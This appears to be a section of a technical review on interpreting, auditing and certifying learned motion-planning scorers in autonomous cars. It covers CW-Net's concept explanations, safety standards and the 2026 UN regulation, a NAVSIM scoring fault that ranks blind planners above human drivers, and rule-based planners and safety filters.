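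The scorer did not cause the stop, so nothing inside the scorer could have explained it. The same is true when the generator causes the braking, because if every candidate trajectory brakes, the car will brake whatever the concepts are. The team left out a fourth case for this reason.

According to the preprint, all the tests took place on a closed course or a private lot, but Tomov's post also mentions public roads around Las Vegas. The team may have added tests after the preprint, because the post appeared with a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* under the same title (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026).

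### What the online study measured

The team recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 participants to test whether the explanations would also work on other people. One group received CW-Net's explanations, and the other received generic explanations so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief.

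The average rating was 3.37 (SD 1.63) with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 (SD 0.89) with the generic ones. The difference, about 1.6 standard deviations, is very large for a study of this kind and unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The explanations changed people's minds, but that isn't evidence that they were faithful, because a convincing false explanation might have done so just as much. The study also used situations selected so that the driver was wrong and the screen pointed towards a better answer. With a precision of 23 percent, the screen must show something false in many other situations, and in some of those the driver's first belief may be right. A harder study would include them, and would ask people to predict what the car will do next instead of whether they agree with a statement.

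Drivers may also be unable to use the information in time. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that drivers needed time to interpret CW-Net's percentages. According to the article, the team's project page warns that a production display must not distract drivers, and describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner.

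### How faithful the concepts are

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful, and MIT News describes the concepts as faithful to the vehicle's decisions. Tomov makes the stronger claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. This contradicts his own account of the cyclist, in which a backup system did the braking.

In the version of the scorer with the concept layer, the reward depends only on the concept values, so differences in those values must have caused the ranking. But the names shown on the screen may not describe what the values contain.

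CW-Net ranks candidates within the same scene, but "Close to cyclist" describes the scene, so it is equally true whether the car waits or passes. If a perfect classifier gave both candidates the same values, R′ would give them the same reward and the planner would have no basis for choosing. The ranking must therefore come from differences between candidates that a scene label doesn't define. For "Approaching stopped vehicle", the difference might be how fast each candidate closes the gap, which would fit the name quite well, or it might be something unrelated to the name that helped R′ copy the original planner.

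Such information can hide in differences too small to notice on a screen. Kenny and colleagues describe the concept values as logits, which become percentages only through a further calculation. For a single concept with probability p, the logit is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 99 percent corresponds to a logit of 4.6, and 99.9 percent to 6.9. That difference of 2.3 is as large as the difference in logits between 50 and 91 percent. If R′ works with the logits, as the paper's notation indicates, two candidates that both show about 99 percent can have quite different rewards. The same applies near zero, so a reading below 1 percent doesn't prove a unit has no influence.

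The results also suggest that the concept values carry information that their names don't describe. CW-Net performed within 1 percent of the original planner, although most of the concepts it reported were wrong. If R′ received only the information in those reported concepts, we would expect the driving to suffer more, unless the choice of trajectory rarely depended on them. Rounding every concept to "present" or "absent" before R′ receives it could test this. If the driving got much worse, the planner must have relied on information that the names don't convey.

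The screen also shows the concepts only for the winning trajectory, although the choice depends on how that trajectory differs from the others. "Close to another vehicle: 72 percent" explains little about the choice if the runner-up also had 72 percent.

CW-Net makes one part of the scorer much easier to investigate, because an engineer can change a concept's value, run R′ again and see which trajectory ranks first. The layers before the classifier still perform most of the scorer's computation, and they are as opaque as before.

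### Reading layers that have no names

Researchers can also train probes on those earlier layers without changing the planner. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a cyclist is present, from a network's internal vectors. The version of CW-Net in the parked-car test works like a probe. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about the property, but the scorer may not use it.

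A simple case shows the difference. Suppose a vector z has two numbers, one for the presence of a cyclist and one for the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the last layer calculates the score as

r = w · z, with w = (0, 1)

A probe can read the cyclist perfectly from the first number, but that number doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero. In general, moving z by an amount α in the direction d changes the score by α(w · d), so a direction affects this layer's output only if w · d isn't zero.

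UniAD is a real example of a planner that fails to use some of its information well. The basic version of RiskMonitor, a collision monitor for UniAD, predicted collisions fairly well from UniAD's internal vectors alone, so those vectors held information about collisions that UniAD's planned trajectories did not avoid.

A probe finds only properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a network that searches for properties without labels, by rewriting each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

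z ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ, with most aⱼ equal to zero

Training finds the fixed vector b and the directions dⱼ, and then a person names each direction after looking at the scenes in which it is active. This could reveal something nobody expected, such as a direction that responds to wet tarmac. But the name is again a guess about what the direction contains, and the part of the original vector that the sum leaves out may affect the score.

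For a scorer, both methods need the same further test, in which the engineer changes the direction for one scene, rescores all the candidates and checks whether the gap between the top two changes.

CW-Net's road tests are unusual. Kenny and colleagues write in the abstract of their *Nature* paper that research into interpreting these planners has surged, but most of it is limited to simulations or toy setups because testing on real cars is difficult. Their planner took a list of detected objects as input and gave each candidate trajectory one reward. A planner such as DrivoR, which works from camera images and predicts six sub-scores, would need its own concept layer and tests of whether the concept names fit.

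## Checking a scorer against safety criteria

CW-Net can help an engineer work out why a car stopped, but an auditor who has to approve the car needs to know whether it meets a stated requirement everywhere it may drive, and whether it will still meet it after the next update.

To check a scorer against a safety criterion, an auditor needs a precise requirement, the part of the system that meets it, evidence from the full range of operating conditions, and a new check after each software change. A learned scorer complicates every step, even for a criterion as simple as keeping a safe distance from cyclists.

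### Stating the requirement

Nobody can test whether a car leaves cyclists "enough room". A testable version might be that when the ego vehicle passes a cyclist at up to 50 km/h, the gap between them never falls below 1.5 metres. (The figures are only an example.)

Even this version leaves some questions open. If the 1.5-metre gap is measured from the side of the car to the side of the cyclist, a car 1.9 metres wide and a cyclist 0.6 metres wide need 0.95 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 2.75 metres between their centre lines. The requirement also has to specify whether it applies to the planned path or the driven one. At 50 km/h, trajectory points half a second apart are about seven metres apart, so the closest approach may fall between two points. Somebody also has to decide whether a stationary car breaks the rule if a cyclist swerves towards it.

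Engineers can settle all of these questions in writing. "Cyclist" is harder to define, because the term may or may not include someone pushing a bicycle, a child on a balance bike or a courier on a cargo trike. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that rules can only partly define categories like "pedestrian", and that people also need examples.

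Developers train a network on examples, but Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set can't replace a specification, which covers every possible case. A training set contains only some of those cases, and nobody can be sure that they are representative.

### Finding the part that keeps the distance

In a hand-written planner, one function might reject any trajectory that leaves a gap of less than 1.5 metres. An auditor can read that function, test it with gaps of 1.49 and 1.51 metres, and trace it back to the requirement.

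A learned scorer has no line of code telling the car to leave 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist. DrivoR has about 40 million weights, and none of them represents that distance. The benchmark formula that many scorers learn from has no term for sideways clearance either. If the car does leave 1.5 metres, the reason may be that human drivers in the training data did so, that the scorer couldn't locate the cyclist exactly and gave higher scores to trajectories further away, or that the generator proposed no trajectory that passed closer.

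The gap also depends on parts of the system outside the scorer. If perception can misplace a cyclist by 20 centimetres and the controller can stray from the plan by 10, the planner has to aim for a gap of 1.8 metres to be sure of a real gap of 1.5. A programmer can add those 30 centimetres to a written rule, but a scorer has to learn the extra margin from examples, and an auditor can't look up whether it has done so.

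### Why a high score isn't a pass

Scores only rank the candidates. If the generator proposes five ways past a cyclist, with gaps from 0.4 to 1.2 metres, the car drives one of them even though all five are below the required minimum gap.

Engineers could add a sub-score that predicts whether the gap stays above 1.5 metres, as Hydra-MDP++ added one for traffic lights. That prediction could be interpreted on its own, and the planner could reject any candidate whose sub-score falls below a threshold.

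A clearance sub-score is only a prediction of whether a trajectory will keep a safe distance. If every chosen trajectory had a sub-score of 0.98 and the scores were right on average, about 20 of every 1,000 passes would come too close. The true number would probably be higher, because choosing the highest score favours candidates that the scorer overrates. A threshold of 0.9999 would limit violations to one in 10,000 if the predictions were accurate, but checking accuracy at that level takes tens of thousands of passes.

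### Evidence from the operating conditions

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its manufacturer intends it to drive itself. Suppose an auditor divides this domain into five kinds of lighting, four of weather, six types of cyclist, five road widths, four speeds, and roads with and without oncoming traffic. There are then 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 4,800 combinations. To bound the failure rate at about 1 percent in each combination, the auditor needs 300 runs of each without a failure, or 1.44 million runs in total.

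Testers can skip many combinations if they have good reason to believe that the results for one also apply to similar ones. That belief is risky with a trained network. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a network may learn incidental details of its training data, that dangerous situations are rare in that data, and that traffic may change after training. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, gives a cycling event and a carnival as examples of situations that could differ strongly from the training data and lead to wrong predictions.

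Houben and colleagues describe three ways to measure how much of the possible range a set of tests covers. They count features of the scene, regions of the network's internal vectors, or the units that the tests activate. Counting activated units is easy to automate because it needs no description of the road. But a test set could activate every unit without including a cyclist at night, so an auditor of this requirement would still need to count scenes.

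### After each software change

When programmers change the traffic-light code in a hand-written planner, they can show that the clearance function hasn't changed. They still have to test how the parts work together, but much of the old evidence remains useful.

Retraining a scorer to handle traffic lights can change any of its weights, which can also change how much room the car leaves cyclists. Gains in some scenes can cancel losses in others when results are averaged, so an auditor has to compare the results from before and after retraining scene by scene. Even that comparison doesn't reveal changes in scenes outside the test set.

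Engineers can limit the effect of an update by freezing parts of the network. Li and colleagues, for example, trained their scorers without changing the planners they were attached to. Retraining such a scorer would invalidate earlier evidence about the choice between candidates, but not evidence about the candidates themselves.

A UN working party took the view that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects the vehicle's approval, according to minutes in *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulation documents. The car makers' representative agreed. The rule covers when a manufacturer must return to the authority, but not how many of the earlier tests it must repeat.

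### What a mathematical proof would need

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a requirement for every input in a defined set, instead of testing some of them. For the cyclist requirement, the statement to prove would be

gap(τ*(o), cyclist(o)) ≥ 1.5 m, for every input o in X

Here X is the set of possible inputs, cyclist(o) is the cyclist's position over time for input o, and τ*(o) is the trajectory the planner chooses. If every candidate passes too close to the cyclist for even one input in X, the statement is false, however good the scorer is.

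If a planner receives a list of objects, engineers can define both X and cyclist(o), because the list gives each cyclist's position as numbers. They still need to assume how the cyclist will move. The proof would cover how the planner uses the list, but not whether the perception system listed the cyclist.

Houben and colleagues note that proofs require a mathematical description of both the inputs and the safety property, which is hard to give for something like the contents of an image. For a planner that works from camera images, nobody has a formula for either. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with about 24,000 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. Houben and colleagues write that safety properties need to hold only for the far smaller set of real images, whose boundaries nobody knows.

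A more practical method starts from one real image and proves that the output stays nearly the same if every pixel changes by a small amount. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all show the same scene with slightly different brightness. It doesn't cover an image in which a cyclist is half a metre further left, because that changes some pixels by much more.

Proofs can also require a lot of computation, even when the statement is clear. A fast method tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. The fast method treats the units as independent, so it gives a range from −1 to 1 and can't prove that the result stays below 0.5. More exact methods track how units depend on each other, but they take much longer on large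 networks.

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) concludes that the opacity of learned planners makes them extremely difficult to formally verify and debug. It reports that developers often restrict learning to higher-level decisions and keep conventional methods for the lower-level ones as a safeguard.

### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in cars, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. As Salay and Czarnecki describe it, engineers list the hazards, set a safety goal for each one, and turn the goals into increasingly detailed requirements for hardware and software. They then check each stage of the design against the one before. Greater risks require more rigorous development, on a scale from A to D.

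The result is a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The standard distinguishes between verification and validation. For the cyclist requirement, verification means checking whether the car keeps 1.5 metres away, and validation means checking whether that distance is enough.

Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in ISO 26262 and worked out how many remain usable when the software lacks a specification or when people can't interpret it. They weighted highly recommended methods twice as much as recommended ones and averaged the results over the four risk levels.

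| Software | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, but without a specification | 50% | 52% |
| With a specification, but not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

An auditor therefore can't use most methods of inspecting software on an opaque scorer, but can still use almost all the methods of testing it. The required clearance from cyclists can be specified quite precisely for the car as a whole, so an auditor could still check it with most of the testing methods. Perception has neither a complete specification nor readable internals, and Salay and Czarnecki's figures don't cover that combination.

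ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a working camera and network miss a cyclist in low sun. Salay and Czarnecki, writing when the standard was still a draft, explain that it directs engineers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and to test them on the whole vehicle and in the field, but doesn't specify how to develop the software.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI components. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around a safety case and leaves the choice of technology to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 allow for machine learning, and neither bans networks that people can't interpret. A developer may use interpretability as evidence, but can also argue from tests, monitoring and safeguards elsewhere in the car.

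### The UN regulation of 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Documents on GlobalAutoRegs list it as UN Regulation No. 185, with a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview from before the vote, explains that UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, such as the EU's members and Japan, which also recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulations, by contrast, are templates that countries such as the United States and China may turn into national law. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected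 to enter into force about a month after adoption.

According to UN News, manufacturers have to do the following:

- run an audited safety management system over the whole life of the automated driving system
- show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible
- demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human
- monitor and report its performance on the road
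- record safety-relevant data in the vehicle

A safety case connects these pieces and must contain claims, arguments and evidence. Inside Global Tech expects the evidence to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

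These summaries don't list interpretability as a requirement, and neither does NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which the US road safety agency outlined the draft. So a manufacturer can apparently seek approval for an opaque scorer by persuading the authority with its safety case.

The authority then has to judge that case, and may have little to compare it with. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it applies the standard of a competent and careful driver, and no approach is presumed better. For the cyclist requirement, one manufacturer might compare its car with recorded human drivers and another with a mathematical model of a careful driver. An earlier proposal for a UN working group on AI, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing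 how manufacturers develop such systems.

The rules may also change again. The working group has asked for a mandate to draft at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

### Judging a planner by its behaviour

With these rules, we judge a planner by what it does. This is a reasonable reply to the demand for interpretability, since we judge brakes and human drivers the same way. It may seem unfair to reject a planner that passes thousands of cyclists at a safe distance because nobody can read its weights.

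Testing can also put an upper bound on the failure rate of a system that nobody understands. If a fleet passes 30,000 cyclists without coming closer than 1.5 metres to any of them, then by the earlier formula for clean runs, the true rate of violations is below about one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. The calculation assumes that the passes are independent, that future cyclists resemble those in the test and that the software stays the same. If the company retrains the scorer after every 5,000 passes and restarts the count, a clean record for one version shows only that its rate is below about one in 1,700.

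Brakes are easier to judge by testing than a scorer is, because engineers can use physics to predict stopping distances at untested speeds. A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 8 m/s², that is about 12 metres from 50 km/h and 24 metres from 70 km/h, so an engineer who has confirmed both can expect about 17 metres from 60 km/h. A scorer that leaves enough room at 50 and 70 km/h could still choose a different candidate at 60 km/h and pass too closely.

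A driving examiner also relies on knowing how people behave. A learner who gives room to a cyclist in a yellow jacket will almost certainly do the same for one in a grey jacket, but a network may not. However, an examiner watches a learner for perhaps an hour, while engineers can test a network in millions of simulated scenes and apply the results to every car that runs the same network.

Behavioural evidence can be enough to approve a planner without an explanation of its internals, provided the tests are representative and measure the right thing. Interpretability would still help auditors decide which untested situations to worry about. The measurements can also be wrong, as an audit of NAVSIM found.

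### A blind planner that outscored human driving

For *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote a planner that received no information about other road users and drove straight ahead from its current speed as if the road were empty. A benchmark for safe driving should rank such a planner far below a human driver.

The team graded it with NAVSIM version 2.2 on all 12,146 ordinary test scenes, using the library versions in the benchmark's public instructions. They also tested a second blind planner that followed the route on the map. Then they graded everything again with a diagnostic that bypassed one faulty step.

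| Planner | Receives other road users? | EPDMS with the fault | EPDMS with the diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, straight ahead | No | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Blind, follows the route | No | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Replay of the human driver | Yes | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | Yes | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Yes | 67.1 | 86.2 |

With the fault, both blind planners beat the human. With the diagnostic, they came last.

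The faulty step comes just before the simulated drive. NAVSIM sets the speeds in a trajectory to zero and estimates them again by fitting a smooth motion to the positions. To do this, it solves a system of 40 linear equations using a pseudoinverse, a generalised form of division for grids of numbers.

A pseudoinverse divides by quantities called singular values, after discarding those too close to zero. If the program keeps a singular value of 0.000001, dividing by it turns a rounding error of 0.0001 into an error of 100. Such calculations often fail this way, but Wei and colleagues didn't determine what went wrong inside the library.

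The same equations gave very different answers in different software. In one example, a high-precision calculation gave a starting speed of about 12.5 m/s and accelerations of at most 1 m/s², while the affected installation gave a starting speed of −491 m/s and accelerations of up to 306,000 m/s². Across 32 scenes, the median trajectory should have ended about 20 metres away, but in the simulated drive it ended more than five kilometres away.

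A car five kilometres off the road should get a score of zero. It didn't because of EPDMS's exception for rules that the human driver also broke, which Wei and colleagues call forgiveness:

result used for a rule = 1, if the human's simulated drive scores 0 on it; otherwise the planner's own result

NAVSIM simulates the human's recorded trajectory with the same faulty step, so the simulated trajectory also ended up kilometres off the road and failed the checks for the drivable area, driving direction and lane keeping. The benchmark then counted every planner's failures on these checks as passes. For the straight-ahead planner, this changed a failure into a pass in more than 99.9 percent of scenes for each check.

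The rule hardly affected the collision check, because a simulated car that ends up far from the scene rarely hits anyone. The blind planner's simulated drives strayed furthest from its plans, by a median of 68 kilometres, compared with seven for the human and four for PDM-Closed. It also failed the collision check least often, in 4.9 percent of scenes, compared with 10.7 percent for the human and 16.7 percent for PDM-Closed.

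Turning off the forgiveness rule without correcting the numerical fault reduced the scores of the human, PDM-Closed and the straight-ahead planner to practically zero. Correcting the fault but keeping the rule put the blind planner last again. So the reversed ranking occurred only when both were present.

The diagnostic calculates speeds directly from the distances between positions for both the planner and the human. Wei and colleagues don't propose it as a new benchmark. They also ran NAVSIM's unchanged scoring code with newer libraries on 450 scenes, which removed the fault. The human's score rose from 78.8 to 98.8, and the blind planner's fell from 81.8 to 12.5.

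### How far the finding reaches

The audit covers one way of scoring, in one software configuration, on one type of processor, so it doesn't show that published NAVSIM results are wrong. Teams rarely publish the exact versions of their numerical libraries, so nobody knows how often the fault has affected a reported score.

Some evidence suggests that the fault hasn't affected all published results. Wei and colleagues regraded one planner's published trajectories from Navhard, NAVSIM's test of difficult scenes. They got 41.74 with the newer libraries, almost exactly the published 41.7, and 0 with the affected installation. On the ordinary test, teams report EPDMS figures of 85 to 90 for DiffusionDrive and similar planners, which are closer to the diagnostic's 85.3 than to the faulty 73.7. That comparison is only indirect evidence, since those planners differ in other ways.

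The fault can affect training as well as testing, because many scorers learn from labels produced by the same kind of simulation. A scorer trained on labels from an affected installation could learn to give high scores to trajectories that leave the road.

An auditor therefore has to check the test software as well after each software change. Here, the version of a numerical library changed the ranking even though the planners and the written rules stayed the same. Wei and colleagues recommend that teams publish their library versions, report how often forgiveness turns a failure into a pass, check that simulated cars stay near their planned paths, and include blind planners in every test. If a blind planner ranks first, something is wrong, although a last-place rank doesn't prove that the benchmark measures safe driving.

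### Does a good NAVSIM score predict good driving?

Even a correctly installed NAVSIM simulates only four seconds from a recorded moment, without letting the planner replan. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch, 2026) compared NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, where planners drive whole routes in a simulator and other cars react to them. Of the 15 planners whose published results it collected, eight had complete scores on both benchmarks.

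They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of planners and d is the difference between a planner's two ranks. Three of the eight planners had the same rank on both benchmarks, four moved by one place and one moved by two. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90.

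NAVSIM's original score, PDMS, correlates with the closed-loop score much better than the older measure, a plan's distance from the human's path. For seven planners, the correlation between that distance and the closed-loop score was −0.36, which could easily be chance. PDMS therefore seems useful for choosing which planners to test further, although eight planners are a small sample and the published versions may differ in their training data.

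The separate terms predicted the closed-loop score less well than the total:

| NAVSIM measure | Correlation with Bench2Drive's driving score |
|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

A slightly better collision score on NAVSIM is weak evidence of better closed-loop driving. The low correlation of 0.45 doesn't show that collisions are unimportant, though, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on this term, which left little difference to rank. With only eight planners, the correlation could also be due to chance.

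SafeDrive had the best results for collisions, the drivable area and time to collision, but came third on PDMS and fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang, Jiang and colleagues blame overly cautious driving, which leads to penalties for slowness and for running out of time. This explanation is doubtful, because they also write that the scoring method used for the comparison leaves slow driving out of the driving score and relaxes the time limit.

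The driving score isn't a direct measure of safety either. It is the share of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5. A car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route gets the same score as one that drives half the route perfectly and then stops. Neither benchmark's score includes the distance between the car and a cyclist, so an auditor would have to measure it separately, on the path the car actually drives.

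## Written rules in place of the scorer or around it

Written rules are easier to check than a neural scorer. They can score the candidates in its place, remove candidates before or after it ranks them, or stop the car when no candidate is acceptable.

### PDM-Closed: rules that do the scoring

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built PDM-Closed around the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following traffic that is more than twenty years old:

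acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it should keep. The car stops accelerating when it reaches the target speed or when the gap shrinks to s*. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ by hand.

In each planning cycle, PDM-Closed does the following:

1. It searches the map for lanes along the route and takes their centre line.
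2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 candidates by applying IDM with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, on the centre line and one metre to either side.
4. It simulates each candidate for four seconds with a controller and a simple model of the car.
5. It scores the simulated drives and takes the best one.
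6. If it expects even that one to collide within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

The scoring rules closely resemble nuPlan's score, which is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. An engineer can recalculate every term, so if the car brakes on a clear road, they can easily find the forecast or threshold responsible.

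In an earlier example, a neural scorer let progress outweigh a 4 percent collision risk. That can't happen with PDM-Closed, because it predicts a single future for each road user, and in that future a candidate trajectory either hits someone or doesn't. For the same reason, its score can't represent a 4 percent risk.

### How rules compare with a neural scorer

In Dauner and colleagues' tests, IDM alone scored 76 with recorded traffic and 77 with traffic that reacts to the car. PDM-Closed scored 93 and 92, while the best neural planner scored 73 and 72. A hybrid version then won the 2023 nuPlan contest against 24 other teams. Its neural network changed only the part of each trajectory after the first two seconds. The simulator's controller ignores that part, so the written rules determined how the car drove.

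Pei and colleagues list more recent results. They took PDM-Closed's scores from earlier work, and they measured the scores of their own planner, ExecDiffuser, and averaged them over five training runs.

| nuPlan test | PDM-Closed (quoted) | ExecDiffuser (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set, recorded traffic | 92.84 | 92.37 |
| Standard set, reacting traffic | 92.12 | 87.11 |
| Hard set, recorded traffic | 65.08 | 79.13 |
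| Hard set, reacting traffic | 75.19 | 74.61 |

The written rules lead in three of the four tests but trail by 14 points on the hard set with recorded traffic. Their lead on the standard set with reacting traffic may be partly due to the simulator, where the other cars also use IDM and, according to Dauner and colleagues, are unrealistically passive. PDM-Closed also benefits from scoring its candidates almost exactly as the benchmark does. nuPlan gives every planner the true positions of other road users, which no car on the road has.

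*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested PDM-Closed on rare situations. The planner again came first, but scored only 42 percent. It passed a parked car in just one of ten overtaking scenarios, the one with no oncoming traffic, and otherwise stopped behind it. We would expect this from a planner whose candidates stay within a metre of the centre line. PDM-Closed also did worse than plain IDM when pedestrians stepped into the road, which the paper links to the fact that it evaluates speed profiles over only two seconds.

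Pei and colleagues made the fairest comparison by having different selectors choose from the same candidates. Their written cost function adds up seven measures with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for collision risk, 1.0 for leaving the drivable area and 0.3 for lack of progress, plus a penalty for departing from the previous plan. Selection regret was 1.82 with this written cost and 0.62 with the learned scorer. In closed-loop driving with reacting traffic, the written cost scored 84.18 and the learned scorer 87.11. The team tried only one written cost, so a better one might narrow the gap.

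### Learning the rules from driving data

Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025), in *FLoRA*, kept the rules readable but let a program learn them from human driving. Each rule says that if certain conditions hold, the plan must do something:

- The plan must always stay in the drivable area.
- If the time to collision is always safe, the plan must always be comfortable.
- If the plan exceeds the speed limit, it must overtake at some point.

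Ordinary code gives each condition a value between −1 and 1, where a positive value means true and a larger one means more clearly true. "Always" takes the condition's lowest value over time, and "at some point" takes its highest. "If A then B" has the value max(−A, B).

Suppose a plan accelerates sideways at up to 1.5 m/s² and the learned comfort limit is 0.9 m/s². The comfort value is tanh(0.9 − 1.5), or −0.54. If the time-to-collision value is a safe 0.8, the second rule gives max(−0.8, −0.54) = −0.54, so the plan breaks the rule. If a collision threatens and that value is −0.3, the rule gives max(0.3, −0.54) = 0.3 and allows the same swerve.

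The training data contain only good driving, so a program that looks for rules with high values soon finds useless ones, such as "the car is in its lane or it isn't". Training therefore keeps tightening the thresholds and favours "and" over "or". In the team's test, removing either measure made every rule trivial, while the chosen settings produced no trivial rules.

When used to choose among PDM-Closed's candidates, the learned rules scored 0.92 with recorded traffic and 0.93 with reacting traffic. PDM-Closed's own rules scored 0.90 and 0.91, and a neural scorer scored 0.79 and 0.81. The learned rules also scored higher than the other two methods when three other generators supplied the candidates.

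However, FLoRA's rules received the true recorded movements of other cars over the next four seconds, which a planner on the road can only predict. Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan write that they took this set-up from PDM-Closed, but Dauner and colleagues describe PDM-Closed as predicting those movements by assuming constant speed. If the two sets of rules had different information, that may explain part of the small gap between them.

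Each learned rule is easy to read, and reading it can expose a fault. The third rule, for example, sets no upper limit on speed while overtaking. But the complete system combines ten learned structures, from which the team extracted 124 rules built on 83 hand-designed conditions. Working out how these rules jointly rank two similar trajectories requires a computer.

The extracted rule may also differ from what the program calculates. During training, each link between conditions is a blend of "and" and "or", and the extracted rule keeps only the one with the larger weight. Little is lost if that weight is 0.99, but if it is 0.55, the rule describes only about half of the calculation.

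### A filter that overrules the top score

Motional's DriveIRL planner, described by Phan-Minh and colleagues, combines a rule-based filter with a neural scorer. For each candidate, the filter calculates what would happen if the car followed it for one second and then braked firmly, at 2.5 m/s². The calculation assumes that all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s² from the start. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the filter removes the candidate before scoring.

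Suppose the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead are both driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 22 metres apart. The vehicle ahead would stop after 10²/(2 × 3.5) = 14.3 metres. A candidate that holds its speed covers 10 metres in the first second and another 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres while braking. The final gap is therefore 22 + 14.3 − 30 = 6.3 metres. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Score | Distance until the car stops | Final gap | Result |
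|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up at 1.5 m/s² | 1.8 | 37.2 m | −0.9 m | Removed |
| Hold speed | 1.5 | 30.0 m | 6.3 m | Kept |
| Slow down at 1 m/s² | 0.4 | 25.7 m | 10.6 m | Kept |

Speeding up scored best, but the car holds its speed. The real filter also limits how abruptly the braking starts, which lengthens all three stopping distances but doesn't change which candidates pass.

The rule checks the braking as well as the trajectory, so a car that follows an accepted candidate for the next tenth of a second can still brake safely from there, provided that the other vehicles behave as assumed. Phan-Minh and colleagues call this a recursive safety guarantee.

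In 3,000 simulated test scenes, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.3 to 0.1 percent and tailgating from 1.7 to 0.6 percent, but it also slightly reduced progress and comfort. The test drives on the Las Vegas Strip were too short to show much, but safety drivers took over twice because of undesired behaviour in 11 miles without the filter, and never for that reason in 8.5 miles with it.

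The filter also improved what the scorer learned. DriveIRL's training target is the candidate closest to the expert's path, but that candidate isn't always safe. When the team picked the target without first removing unsafe candidates, the collision rate in another test rose from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

A filter can also run after the scorer. If each candidate's score is independent of the others, the highest-scoring candidate that passes the filter is the same whether filtering happens before or after scoring, though filtering first saves computation. In a scorer like DrivoR, where candidates exchange information, removing some of them first can change the scores of the rest. PDM-Closed's emergency brake is simpler, because it checks only the highest-scoring candidate and doesn't try the next one if that fails. TOAD's veto also comes last, but it uses another neural scorer instead of a written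 rule.

### ExecDiffuser's narrow mask and emergency stop

Pei and colleagues' mask rejects a candidate for only two reasons, both within the next three seconds:

- **Leaving the drivable area.** More than 5 percent of the area the car sweeps over may not lie outside it, and the car's centre may stray by at most 30 centimetres.
- **Imminent collision.** The car's outline, widened by 15 centimetres on each side, may not overlap another road user's predicted outline by more than 0.05 square metres. The time to collision may not fall below one second.

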